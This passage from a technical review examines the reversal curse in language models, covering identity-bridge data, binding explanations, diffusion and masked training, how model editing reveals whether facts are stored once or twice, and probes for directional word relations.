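| Output: a husband's name | highest for the right husband | 0 |

The upper-right block, which would link Bob to Alice, is empty. The word "wife" raises the scores of all the wives equally, so the model has no basis for choosing among them. Ma and colleagues built the link between the relations into the model by making the vector for "wife" the negative of the vector for "husband". The model still fails at "B is A", which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that order matters more than meaning.

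If we ignore the relation words, a single couple shows why the block stays empty. W is then a two-by-two matrix, and it must have a 1 in the lower left to link Alice to Bob. With only that entry, the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the singular values add up to 1. Adding the reverse link puts a 1 in the upper right, which makes the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and raises the sum to 2, so the matrix with the smaller sum is the one without the reverse link.

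Ma and colleagues then add an "identity bridge", statements that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These statements force both diagonal entries to be at least 1. If the upper-right entry is 0, the rows are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the sum is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, both rows are (1, 1) and the sum is 2, so the matrix with the smaller sum now includes the reverse link. Ma and colleagues prove that, in the full model with the added data, the correct wife gets a higher score than every other answer.

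In a real model, the method works only in part. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented couples. With the husbands alone, it named no wives correctly, while with the added data it named about half. This depended heavily on the details:

- The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Ma and colleagues had to replace it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and it helped to repeat each original fact six times.
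- The model was nearly always right when the names were single-token numbers, but only about 10% of the time with names of three tokens.
- Early in training, it usually answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob", because it had learned to copy the name after "wife of".

The result is also less surprising given the wording that worked. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" never mentions Bob, but it trains the model to predict "Alice" after a phrase about somebody's wife. This fits the conclusion of *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) that a model learns the reverse only if training requires it to predict A. Whether the model then stores the fact once or twice is a separate question.

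### One person, two representations

Next-token training does not always lead to the reversal curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained standard transformers in which every person and every relation had its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data contained both directions of each fact for some people and only one direction for the rest. Wang and Sun then tested the models on the missing direction.

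The mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98 across four model depths and four amounts of data. This measure averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. These are the best values reached at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they are far above chance.

The bilinear scores discussed earlier show how using one vector per person could make up for a one-way training objective. Suppose the vector a stands for Alice and b for Bob, both as inputs and as answers. If the model scores husbands with a matrix M and wives with its transpose M', then b'Ma = a'M'b. Both directions of the fact get the same score, so a training step that raises one also raises the other. The one-layer model of Jeon and colleagues lacks this link because Y(B, A) and Y(A, B) are separate numbers. A real transformer may not compute exactly these scores.

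Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token appearing in the names of ten people. Standard transformers now got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, regardless of depth. Wang and Sun propose two reasons, both versions of the binding problem, the question of how a network combines scattered information into one concept.

One reason is inconsistency between how the model represents an entity in the input and how it represents the same entity as an answer. When Alice's name is in the input, the lower layers combine its tokens into a representation of her, but when she is the answer, the upper layers form a representation that leads to her name. The training objective doesn't force these two representations to match, so what the model learns about Alice as an answer may not be available when she is the subject.

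The other is entanglement. A model that computes its representations of people from their names cannot adjust one person's without also affecting others'. Let α and β be the activations inside a layer for two people, and let g₁ and g₂ be the changes that training calls for in their representations. One step of gradient descent then changes the first person's representation by an amount proportional to

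|α|²g₁ + (α · β)g₂

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), this is 2g₁ + g₂, so a change meant for one person also reaches the other at half strength. Similar names tend to produce more overlap.

To test the inconsistency explanation, Wang and Sun trained a joint-embedding model to predict the answer's vector instead of its name. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right person's vector than to other people's vectors in the same batch. This model could reverse many facts. It did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared each token, which fits the entanglement account. Replacing part of the model with a memory layer, which can store each name almost separately, improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

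These experiments show that a transformer can learn to reverse facts, but they don't show that the two proposed causes explain why large chatbots fail to. Wang and Sun chose in advance where the model should form its concepts, and they gave each person exactly one name. They note that the memory layer would make learning harder if one thing had several names. However, their account fits Ma and colleagues' finding that the identity bridge works best when names are single tokens.

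### Choosing an answer and recalling it

Models that cannot recall an answer can sometimes choose it from a list. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the experiment with invented celebrities on six small chat models. They gave a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four options, where guessing gets 25%:

| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
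|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The ranges cover the six models. Scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response.

Lin and colleagues conclude that models tend to start from names when they recall facts about people. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the subject of that fact was a name in 70% to 100% of cases. This explains the pattern in the table. A model trained with names first can start from each name in the options and recall the description. A model trained with descriptions first hasn't learned to recall in that direction, so it does no better than chance when the name is among the options, even though it can produce the name when asked an open question.

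Success at multiple choice is poor evidence that a model can retrieve A from B. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of their 13 models. They conclude that the models know the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But the options in a reverse question include A, so a model could also choose correctly by recalling B from A. The results do show that the fact is in the weights in some form, so failing an open question does not mean it is missing.

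### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To write, they start from blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of going from left to right. When A is hidden in the sentence "A is B", such a model learns to predict A from B, which a left-to-right model never learns from that sentence.

Jeon and colleagues point out that this alone does not explain success on the reverse question, because the blank comes before B in training and after B in the reverse question. Their explanation again uses the matrix Y. When A is hidden, B contributes αY(A, B) to A's score, where α is the attention weight from the blank to B. Training raises Y(A, B). In many current models, position affects only the attention scores, so the reverse question uses the same entry of Y with a different α. Jeon and colleagues prove that the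 attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, under assumptions that may not hold in real models.

They tested this by changing how a one-layer diffusion model represents position. With texts of ten tokens, every version scored at least 98% in the trained order. In reverse, a version that added position to each token's embedding scored 11.5%. One that used position only to rotate the queries and keys scored 43.1%, and one that only adjusted the attention scores by distance scored 99.8%. A left-to-right model of similar size scored 0%.

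Large models show a similar contrast between the two kinds of training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned five of them on facts in one direction and tested both:

| Model | Type | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed | Parent-to-child facts, reversed | Child-to-parent facts, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% | 43.7% |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
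| Llama 3.1 8B | left-to-right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | left-to-right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | left-to-right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Dream may do worse than LLaDA on T-REx because its developers started from a left-to-right model.

The diffusion models still have a gap, and order is not the only cause. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and on questions in the same form. The model then scored 92% on "Who is A's parent?" and 47% on "Who is B's child?", but only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question and keeps the trained order. In this test, unfamiliar wording lowered the score more than reversal did. The paper also found that 27% of the errors came from names the model had put together wrongly from their parts. Hiding whole names during training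 and adding some reversed facts raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by only three points.

Jeon and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover when a model should reverse a fact and when it shouldn't. In their simplified model, Y(A, B) records that B is evidence for A, whatever the relation between them. The mechanism that helps a model recall Alice from Bob could therefore also make "dog" more likely at the end of "an animal is a kind of".

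### Recall and similarity

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve one stored item from another, and the similarity of their vectors does not determine whether retrieval works. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, each person's embedding has a single 1 in a different position, so every pair of people has a cosine of 0. The model trained only on husbands can retrieve Bob from Alice but not Alice from Bob, while the model with the identity bridge can do both. The two models have identical embeddings and differ only in W.

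A high cosine between the activations for two names also doesn't show that a model can recall either name from the other. In the earlier example of a bilinear score, two vectors had a cosine of 0.8, but the score was 2.0 in one order and 0.8 in the other. A model that uses such scores to retrieve facts may recall the second item from the first but not the reverse.

One-way recall also does not show that a model rates A as more similar to B than B is to A. Tversky attributed asymmetric similarity ratings to a difference in prominence between the two items, but the reversal curse appears with invented people who are all equally obscure. One-way recall is not evidence that the model represents a relation as directed either, since the models of Zhu and colleagues also showed it for friendship, a symmetric relation.

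## When the reversal failure is repaired, is the fact stored once or twice?

Masked training and some other methods let a model answer reverse questions, but correct answers do not show how the model stores the fact. The same weights may serve both directions, or the model may have learned "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as two separate facts. The difference matters when a developer edits the model, for example so that Alice's husband is now Carl. The model should then also name Alice as Carl's wife if both directions depend on the same weights, but it may not if they depend on different ones.

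Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that masked training produces two separate entries. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, conclude that models trained on family trees can learn one structure that serves both directions. The two groups studied different models and measured different vectors, so both could be right.

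### Masked training

Coda-Forno and colleagues used four benchmarks of invented facts. In each, the training text gives many facts in both directions, so that a model can learn that the relation is reversible, but gives the test facts in only one:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Of its 40,000 three-token statements, 200 have a reverse that the model never sees.
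- Nonsense Entities has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity has the invented people of Berglund and colleagues.
- Semantic Structure has a hierarchy of made-up categories, in which "gruds" stands for dogs and "abmes" for mammals.

They compared masked language modelling, the fill-in-the-blank training used for BERT, with decoder masking. In decoder masking, a left-to-right model reads a copy of the text with some tokens hidden, then learns to predict the complete text. If the copy hides A in "A is B", the model has to predict A after seeing B.

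| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Decoder masking | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0%. Both masked methods also improved reversal on Semantic Structure, where the test in the last column was not well defined. The two methods can't be compared fairly from this table, because outside Simple Reversal the first used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the second used Gemma 3 (4 billion).

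The zeros in the last column show that a model must be trained to predict A before it can answer with A. A companion experiment found the same for B. When B was never masked in training, a masked model could not complete "A is" with B, even though it had seen B in every training example.

Masked training did not simply link the two names regardless of the relation. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, the models never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. The rate of such wrong answers was also 0% in Simple Reversal, but that result is weaker evidence because nearly every entity there has its own correct answer for every relation.

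To find out how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the feedforward steps. Some researchers regard these as a memory, in which the pattern of active units determines what the step adds. For 20 facts, they recorded this pattern at the position where the model produces its answer, and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between patterns. The patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart under both methods. In the masked language model, they were about as far apart as the patterns for unrelated facts.

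They then tested whether the vectors for a fact and its reverse differ by a constant offset. They subtracted the reverse's vector from the fact's and trained a linear probe to distinguish the result from the difference between the vectors for two facts that are not reverses of each other. With decoder masking, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source entity.

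Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the fact is stored twice, though they note that a linear probe cannot rule out a nonlinear link between the two copies. Wang and Sun had earlier claimed, without testing it, that masking and data augmentation leave the two directions unintegrated.

### Relation matrices in family trees

Kim and colleagues trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members and the same structure. Two couples each have a son and a daughter, and a son of one couple is married to a daughter of the other, with a son and a daughter of their own. Eight relations, such as husband and sister, give 36 facts per family. The training text contains all 36 facts for half of the families. For the other half, it omits the 12 facts that name someone's father or mother, and the model has to infer them. For example,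 the text includes the fact that Jacob's son is Dalton, and the model has to name Dalton's father.

Whether the models succeeded depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so favours solutions with small weights. Kim and colleagues tried nine strengths, from 0 to 6, with three random starting points for each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained at strengths below 1 all did badly on the missing facts. At higher strengths, some models were nearly perfect while others still failed, depending on the starting point. For closer study, the researchers chose models that scored above 98% or below 40%. The low-scoring models may have been doing little more than guessing, since each family has three fathers and three mothers.

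They then tried three ways of describing a relation between a subject, with activation s at the end of its name, and an object, with activation o:

| Probe | What it assumes | Accuracy in models that reverse correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | o is close to s + v, with one vector v per relation | near zero, except for husband and wife |
| Linear | Ws + c is close to the activation just before the model writes the object's name | around or below chance |
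| Bilinear | s'Mo is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for others | above 95% at its peak, in layers 6 to 9 |

Chance is one third because a probe that ignores the subject can still choose among three candidates in the right family. In the models that failed to reverse, none of the three probes found a consistent structure.

For some relations, no single offset could work exactly. If s + v gives the father, then a brother and sister with different vectors would have different fathers. This does not explain why translation also failed for "brother" and "sister", which pair people one to one in these families.

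The bilinear probe's matrix has 896 × 896 entries, about 800,000, while the translation probe has 896 numbers. This size advantage alone cannot explain the result, because Kim and colleagues tested the bilinear probe on families it had not seen, and it failed on the models that could not reverse.

The contrast with the linear probe is harder to interpret. A bilinear score is itself a linear map followed by a dot product. The linear probe also targeted a different activation, and the researchers estimated its matrix from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it to the pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that linear maps between people's activations fail.

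### What the matrix tests add

If the transpose of a relation's matrix describes the inverse relation, one matrix is enough for both directions. Kim and colleagues found that the transposed husband matrix identified wives, the transposed sister matrix identified brothers, and so on.

This result follows almost automatically from how the matrices were fitted. The husband matrix is the M that brings s'Mo closest to a table of who is whose husband, with a penalty for large entries. The table of wives is the transpose of that table. Swapping the two people throughout the calculation therefore turns the best husband matrix into its transpose, which must be the best wife matrix if the penalty is equally strong. So if a probe for wives works, the transpose test must work too, even if the model uses different weights to answer the two questions.

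The product test is more informative. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave a matrix that identified fathers, and three other combinations also worked. Matrices that fit well individually don't always combine correctly, because the product also depends on how the people's vectors are arranged. The middle layers therefore seem to represent several relations in a common format.

That format need not contain a stored link between each pair of people. The same matrices work for families the probe wasn't trained on, so the information about a particular family must be in the activations for its members' names. Since all the families have the same shape, a model could store each person's place in the tree, such as "father in the youngest couple", and compute every relation from those places. Each place would then be stored once and used for both directions of a relation.

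### Why the distances and the matrices need not disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Coda-Forno and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | masked tokens | next-token prediction with weight decay |
| Facts | mostly arbitrary pairs | families of identical shape |
| Vectors | at the answer position, for a whole fact | at the end of each person's name |
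| Link sought | short distance or constant offset | one matrix per relation |
| Edits to one direction | none | 50 per model |

The two papers' findings about training are compatible. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model must be trained to predict the source. Kim and colleagues' models were trained to do this, because each training document lists a whole family's facts in random order. A model often had to predict "Jacob" after a sentence about Dalton, even though the text never called Jacob his father.

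A small example shows how cosine distance and an offset probe can both miss a link that a single matrix contains. Four people sit around a square table, and their vectors are

Ann = (1, 0), Ben = (0, 1), Cat = (−1, 0), Dev = (0, −1)

Ben is on Ann's left, Cat is on Ben's left, Dev is on Cat's left, and Ann is on Dev's left. Let M be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let x and y be the vectors for two of these people. Then x'My is 1 if y is on x's left, and 0 or −1 otherwise. Similarly, x'M'y, which uses the transpose of M, is 1 if y is on x's right, so one matrix is enough to find who is on either side.

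Suppose the vector at the answer position is the answer's vector. "Who is on Ann's left?" then gives Ben's vector, (0, 1), and the reverse question, "Who is on Ben's right?", gives Ann's, (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0. The answers to "Who is on Ann's left?" and "Who is on Ben's left?" also have a cosine of 0, so by this measure the reverse question is no closer to the original than a question about a different fact.

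An offset probe does no better. Subtracting the reverse answer from the forward answer gives these vectors for the four facts:

(−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1)

These vectors come in opposite pairs, so they average to zero. Any weighted sum that gives one vector a high score gives its opposite an equally low score, so a linear probe cannot find a common direction.

Real activations also contain information about the question, so the example does not show that masked models have such a matrix. But it weakens Coda-Forno and colleagues' assumption that a unified representation would bring a fact and its reverse closer together than unrelated facts. The two questions have different names as answers, so keeping their vectors apart at the answer position would help the model answer correctly, whether it stores the fact once or twice.

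The example doesn't show that offsets and matrices are mutually exclusive either. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a constant offset between the embeddings of corresponding entities, and a bilinear probe reached 81.1% accuracy on the same embeddings.

### Changing one direction

Editing gives more direct evidence than either kind of probe. Kim and colleagues edited the models' record of one woman's husband, replacing him with another member of the same family. They used a single sentence and adjusted only part of the feedforward step in one layer. They then asked for the new husband's wife and children, and for the children's father. The models learned the new fact almost perfectly whether or not they could reverse facts. The change usually carried over to the related facts in models that could reverse, but almost never in the others.

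This is good evidence that the two directions share weights in the successful models, but weaker evidence that the bilinear structure is responsible. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy explained 94% of the variance in how well edits carried over (R² = 0.939), but much of this could reflect a split between models that learned the family structure and models that did not. Edits also spread best from layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear probe worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits work best where the structure is still forming.

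In ordinary pretrained models, edits rarely carry over. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, changed facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England" and then asked for the capital of England. The expected answer is now Paris. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, used the same benchmark for the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream:

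| Model and edit | Edited statement | Reworded, same direction | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one direction (AlphaEdit) | 98.45% | 91.41% | 0.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B, one direction (ROME) | 98.12% | 91.54% | 0.26% |
| LLaDA 8B, one direction | 95.53% | 73.03% | 22.52% |
| Dream 7B, one direction | 94.93% | 88.43% | 20.13% |
| LLaDA 8B, both directions | 98.49% | 84.56% | 63.24% |
| Dream 7B, both directions | 97.65% | 96.25% | 83.57% |

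The edits barely changed accuracy on the reverse questions. LLaDA scored 22.35% before any edit and 22.52% after, and Dream scored 20.26% before and 20.13% after. (Xu and colleagues removed facts that a model already preferred, so their models started at zero.) The third column shows that the edits did spread to new wordings. This matters because an edit tied to one exact sentence would not reach the reverse question even if the model stored the fact only once.

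Guo and colleagues also traced the reason in LLaDA, where the first attention layer copies information about the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible, and the next feedforward layers use the combined vector to look up the answer. The vector therefore depends on which entity appears in the question. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly a question activates an edit, on a scale where 1 means fully. An edit in one direction scored about 0.61 on reworded questions but only 0.08 on reverse questions. Adding a separate edit for the reverse direction raised the score on reverse questions to 0.56.

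These results suggest, with some reservations, that the diffusion models store the fact twice. The editing method writes to the vector for one direction, so it might miss weights that both directions share. A fine-tuning method without that restriction also failed to improve the reverse answers, but its edits generalised less well to new wordings. The reverse question also has a competing answer, since the model has learned that London is the capital of England. Competition cannot fully explain the failure in the left-to-right models, because Xu and colleagues found that most methods did not even raise the probability of the new answer.

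The phrase "two entries" is ambiguous because word order is different from the direction of prediction. In the one-layer theory of Jeon and colleagues, predicting A from B uses the same number, Y(A, B), in either word order. Predicting B from A uses a different number, Y(B, A), and editing one number need not change the other.

A model can also learn both entries from one statement. With the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues, the two entries are still in different parts of the matrix, so a later edit could change one and leave the other. A model that can reverse a fact after training may therefore become inconsistent when that fact is edited.

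### An experiment that would decide

Nobody seems to have applied both approaches to the same model. The most direct test would use Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked models, with facts that appeared in only one direction in training but that the models could recall in both. A researcher would change "Alice's husband is Bob" to "Alice's husband is Carl", check that the edit works in new wordings, and then ask who Carl's wife is. The researcher would also ask who Bob's wife is, because if the answer to both questions is Alice, the edit has added a fact without updating the old one.

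If the reverse answers change with the edit, the two directions share weights, whatever the cosine distances are. If they stay the same under several editing methods, including ones that can change any layer, separate storage becomes the better explanation. Testing the edits on Kim and colleagues' successful models, where sharing probably exists, would show whether the edits can detect it. Fitting bilinear probes to both sets of models would show whether such a matrix predicts sharing.

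Experiments should also vary the training data independently of the training method. Masked training on the family trees, and next-token training with weight decay on arbitrary pairs, would show whether the difference comes from the masking or from the families' regular structure. Wang and Sun's models learned to reverse randomly paired facts when each person had a single vector, so reversal itself does not require a regular family structure.

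It is less clear whether large pretrained models contain anything like Kim and colleagues' matrices. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear probes on three pretrained models in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* and found only weak evidence of direction in relations such as "is a kind of". But these relations are between word meanings, and a model may store facts about particular people differently.

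## Can a probe tell which way a relation runs?

The activations for "dog" and "animal" may encode which one is a kind of the other, even though their cosine similarity does not. A probe could detect this, but a linear probe takes a single vector, so a researcher first has to combine the two vectors into one. Some ways of combining them discard the order of the words, while others keep the order but let the probe score well without relating one word to the other.

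### Ways to combine two vectors

A researcher can combine two words' vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, or by taking the absolute difference between matching entries. Both operations give the same result in either order, so no probe trained on that result, however powerful, can distinguish "dog, animal" from "animal, dog".

The plain difference, a − b, changes sign when the words change places. Leaving out the constant, a linear probe then computes

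w · (a − b) = w · a − w · b

The probe gives each word a number and subtracts one from the other. Suppose the numbers are 1 for "dog", 3 for "animal" and 4 for "furniture", and the probe counts the second word as a hypernym whenever its number is higher. It correctly accepts "dog, animal" and rejects "animal, dog", but it also wrongly accepts "dog, furniture".

Such a probe has learned to rank words by generality. In a hierarchy, the ranking alone can't show whether one of two words is a kind of the other, but if another measure shows that it is, the ranking gives the direction. BERT seems to contain a ranking like this. Cao and colleagues recount that in 2021 Limisiewicz and Mareček predicted how deep words lie in WordNet's hierarchy using only about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors.

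Another common input is concatenation, which puts the entries of b after those of a in one long vector. A linear probe then has one set of weights, u, for the first word and another, v, for the second:

s(a, b) = u · a + v · b + c

It scores each word separately and adds up the results. It follows that

s(dog, animal) + s(oak, tree) = s(dog, tree) + s(oak, animal)

because both sides contain the same four word scores. The pairs on the left are true and should get positive scores, while those on the right are false and should get negative ones. The two sums could not then be equal, so no linear probe on concatenated vectors can classify all four pairs correctly.

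The probe can still do well on a test that lacks some of these combinations. If "animal" is the second word in many true pairs and few false ones, the probe only needs to give "animal" a high score. Omer Levy and colleagues warned in 2015 that classifiers for hypernyms tend to spot typical general words instead of comparing the two words.

A bilinear probe, which scores a pair as a'Mb, can handle all four pairs and their reversals. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for animals, the second for plants and the third for generality:

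dog = (1, 0, 0), oak = (0, 1, 0), animal = (1, 0, 1), tree = (0, 1, 1)

Let M have the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 0). The score is 2 for "dog, animal" and "oak, tree", 1 for "dog, tree" and "oak, animal", and 0 for "animal, dog" and "tree, oak". A threshold of 1.5 separates the true pairs from the rest. The symmetric part of M contributes 1 when the two words share a subject. The antisymmetric part adds 1 when the second word is more general and subtracts 1 when the first word is.

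A bilinear probe can also rely on the same shortcuts as a simpler one. In many language models, all the vectors share a large component, and multiplying by it gives each word a separate score. A bilinear probe therefore still needs carefully chosen pairs.

### Words from the training set

In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues showed how much the choice of word pairs can matter. They trained a probe on BERT's vectors to decide whether one word is a hypernym of another, using 576 hyponyms from nine categories, such as bird, tool and vegetable. The probe could relate the two words because it had a hidden layer and its input included both vectors, their difference and their entrywise product.

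The probe scored 92.8% when the hypernyms in the test had also appeared in training and 58.5% when both words were new, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that received only the hypernym stayed near 50% in both cases, so the probe was not just recognizing typical hypernyms. It may have learned a separate check for each category, such as whether a word is a bird, and used the other word to choose the check. That would relate the two words without capturing the general relation "is a kind of".

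The 58.5% result is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. With nine categories and a third of the data held out each time, the probe had only about six hypernyms to learn a general rule from. The experiment also did not test direction, because the false pairs joined a word to the wrong category and never reversed a true pair.

Using different words in the training and test sets, as in the 58.5% condition, prevents this kind of lexical leakage, but a probe can still rank the new words by generality. An experiment on verb phrases shows that including each pair in both orders does not prevent this either.

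*Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on examples such as "John shopped in IKEA", which implies "John went to IKEA" but does not follow from it. The test had 892 valid inferences of this kind and their invalid reversals. On a measure where chance is 0% and a perfect ranking is 100%, the model scored 82.9%. The researchers then replaced the first phrase in every example with the word "true", so the model could use only the second phrase. It still scored 48.9%, probably because a general phrase like "went to" is more often a valid conclusion than a specific one.

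The same researchers tried to measure how much the order contributed. They trained the model to separate valid one-way inferences from paraphrases, which hold in both directions. It scored 26.9% with ordinary prompts and 19.8% with prompts that concealed the order by stating each inference both ways. For the invalid reversals, it scored 45.8% and 35.6%. Showing the order therefore added only 7 to 10 points. RoBERTa is an old and fairly small model, but testing with half of the input removed would be just as useful for a new one.

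### Both words in one sentence

A researcher can also let the language model combine the two words, by putting both in a sentence and training a linear probe on the activations. Diera and Scherp did this with Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They took 5,000 word pairs from WordNet, 1,000 for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated, and put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

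They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a probe at each layer to choose among the five classes. Averaging the initial embeddings discards word order, since "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" contain the same tokens. Any information about order in later layers must come from the model's computation, for example from what attention adds to the second word about the first.

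Guessing gives 0.20. At the best layer, the probe reached these accuracies:

| Relation | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Cosines showed almost none of this. In the middle layers of all three models, they were nearly identical for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, and a slight difference reappeared in the last layer only in Llama. The comparison is not quite fair, because Diera and Scherp measured cosines without the sentences they used for the probe. Anisotropy may also explain much of the result, since it pushes nearly all cosines close to 1. Diera and Scherp did not measure cosines for hypernyms, but these would be the same in both orders.

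The probe may have reached the accuracies in the table without using the order of the words, so Diera and Scherp ran an order-swap test. They swapped the two words in each sentence and counted a prediction as correct if the probe now predicted the opposite relation, or still predicted "unrelated" for unrelated words.

| Pairs | Order | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | original | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
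| | reversed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hyponyms | original | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| | reversed | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated words | original | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| | reversed | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Except for unrelated words in Llama, the scores in the original order are higher than before, probably because the probe had fewer relations to choose from.

A probe that ignored order would give the same answer for both orders of a pair and could be right for only one, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 1. For Llama, they add up to 1.69 for hypernym pairs and 1.54 for hyponym pairs. If both accuracies came from the same layer, the probe would have to be right in both orders for at least 69% of the hypernym pairs and 54% of the hyponym pairs. The best layer often differed between the two orders, so these bounds are approximate, but the probe on Llama clearly used the order.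 The evidence is much weaker for hyponym pairs in the smaller models, where the sums are 1.10 and 1.19.

### A gap in the model or in the pairs?

Reversing the pairs lowered Llama's score by 0.07 on hypernym pairs and by 0.24 on hyponym pairs. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent the hierarchy with a bias towards hypernymy. But the two sets of pairs do not overlap, and their words may differ in how general or common they are. The probe could use such differences to guess the class of a pair whatever its order. Using different words for training and testing does not remove these cues, because new words can be general or common too.

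A small example shows how class cues could produce the gap. Let a positive score mean "hyponym" and a negative one "hypernym". Suppose word order contributes 2 in the correct direction for every pair, while word choice adds 3 for pairs from the hyponym set and subtracts 1 for pairs from the hypernym set.

| Pairs | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym set | −2 − 1 = −3, correct | 2 − 1 = 1, correct |
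| Hyponym set | 2 + 3 = 5, correct | −2 + 3 = 1, wrong |

The information about order is equally strong in both sets, yet only the hyponym pairs fail when reversed.

The published numbers also allow the opposite conclusion. A reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair, so one can group the results by the correct answer instead of by the set a pair came from. For Llama, the accuracies are then 0.88 and 0.65 when the correct answer is "hypernym", and 0.89 and 0.81 when it is "hyponym". With this grouping, the probe recognizes hyponymy more reliably, so the gap does not show which relation the model represents better. Training the probe on both orders of every pair would give the two classes the same words and remove the ambiguity.

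Diera and Scherp provide a second kind of evidence by editing Llama's representations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768. They trained a probe on these features and selected the 256 with the largest weights for each relation. Then they either copied those features into the representations of unrelated pairs or removed them from pairs that had the relation.

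| Relation | Unrelated pairs that switched to it | Pairs that stopped being classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Hyponyms | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Antonyms | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Synonyms | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Changing the same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Since removal did less damage to hypernymy, Diera and Scherp suggest that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features and hyponymy in a more compact set. But the gap between 0.35 and 0.41 is small, and the second column counts only pairs that the probe originally classified correctly. There were probably more of those for hyponyms. Dividing by the earlier accuracies of 0.75 and 0.84 almost eliminates the gap, giving 0.47 and 0.49, though this correction is rough because those accuracies come from a different probe. The probe's margin fell much less for hypernyms than for hyponyms,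 by an average of 0.18 standardized units compared with 0.94, but the class cues discussed above could affect the margin too.

These effects are also changes in the probe's answers, not in what Llama writes, as the paper acknowledges. Removing the features a probe weights most is bound to change its answers. The experiment shows that a small share of the dictionary carries most of the information the probe uses, but it doesn't show that Llama uses those features to reason about dogs and animals.

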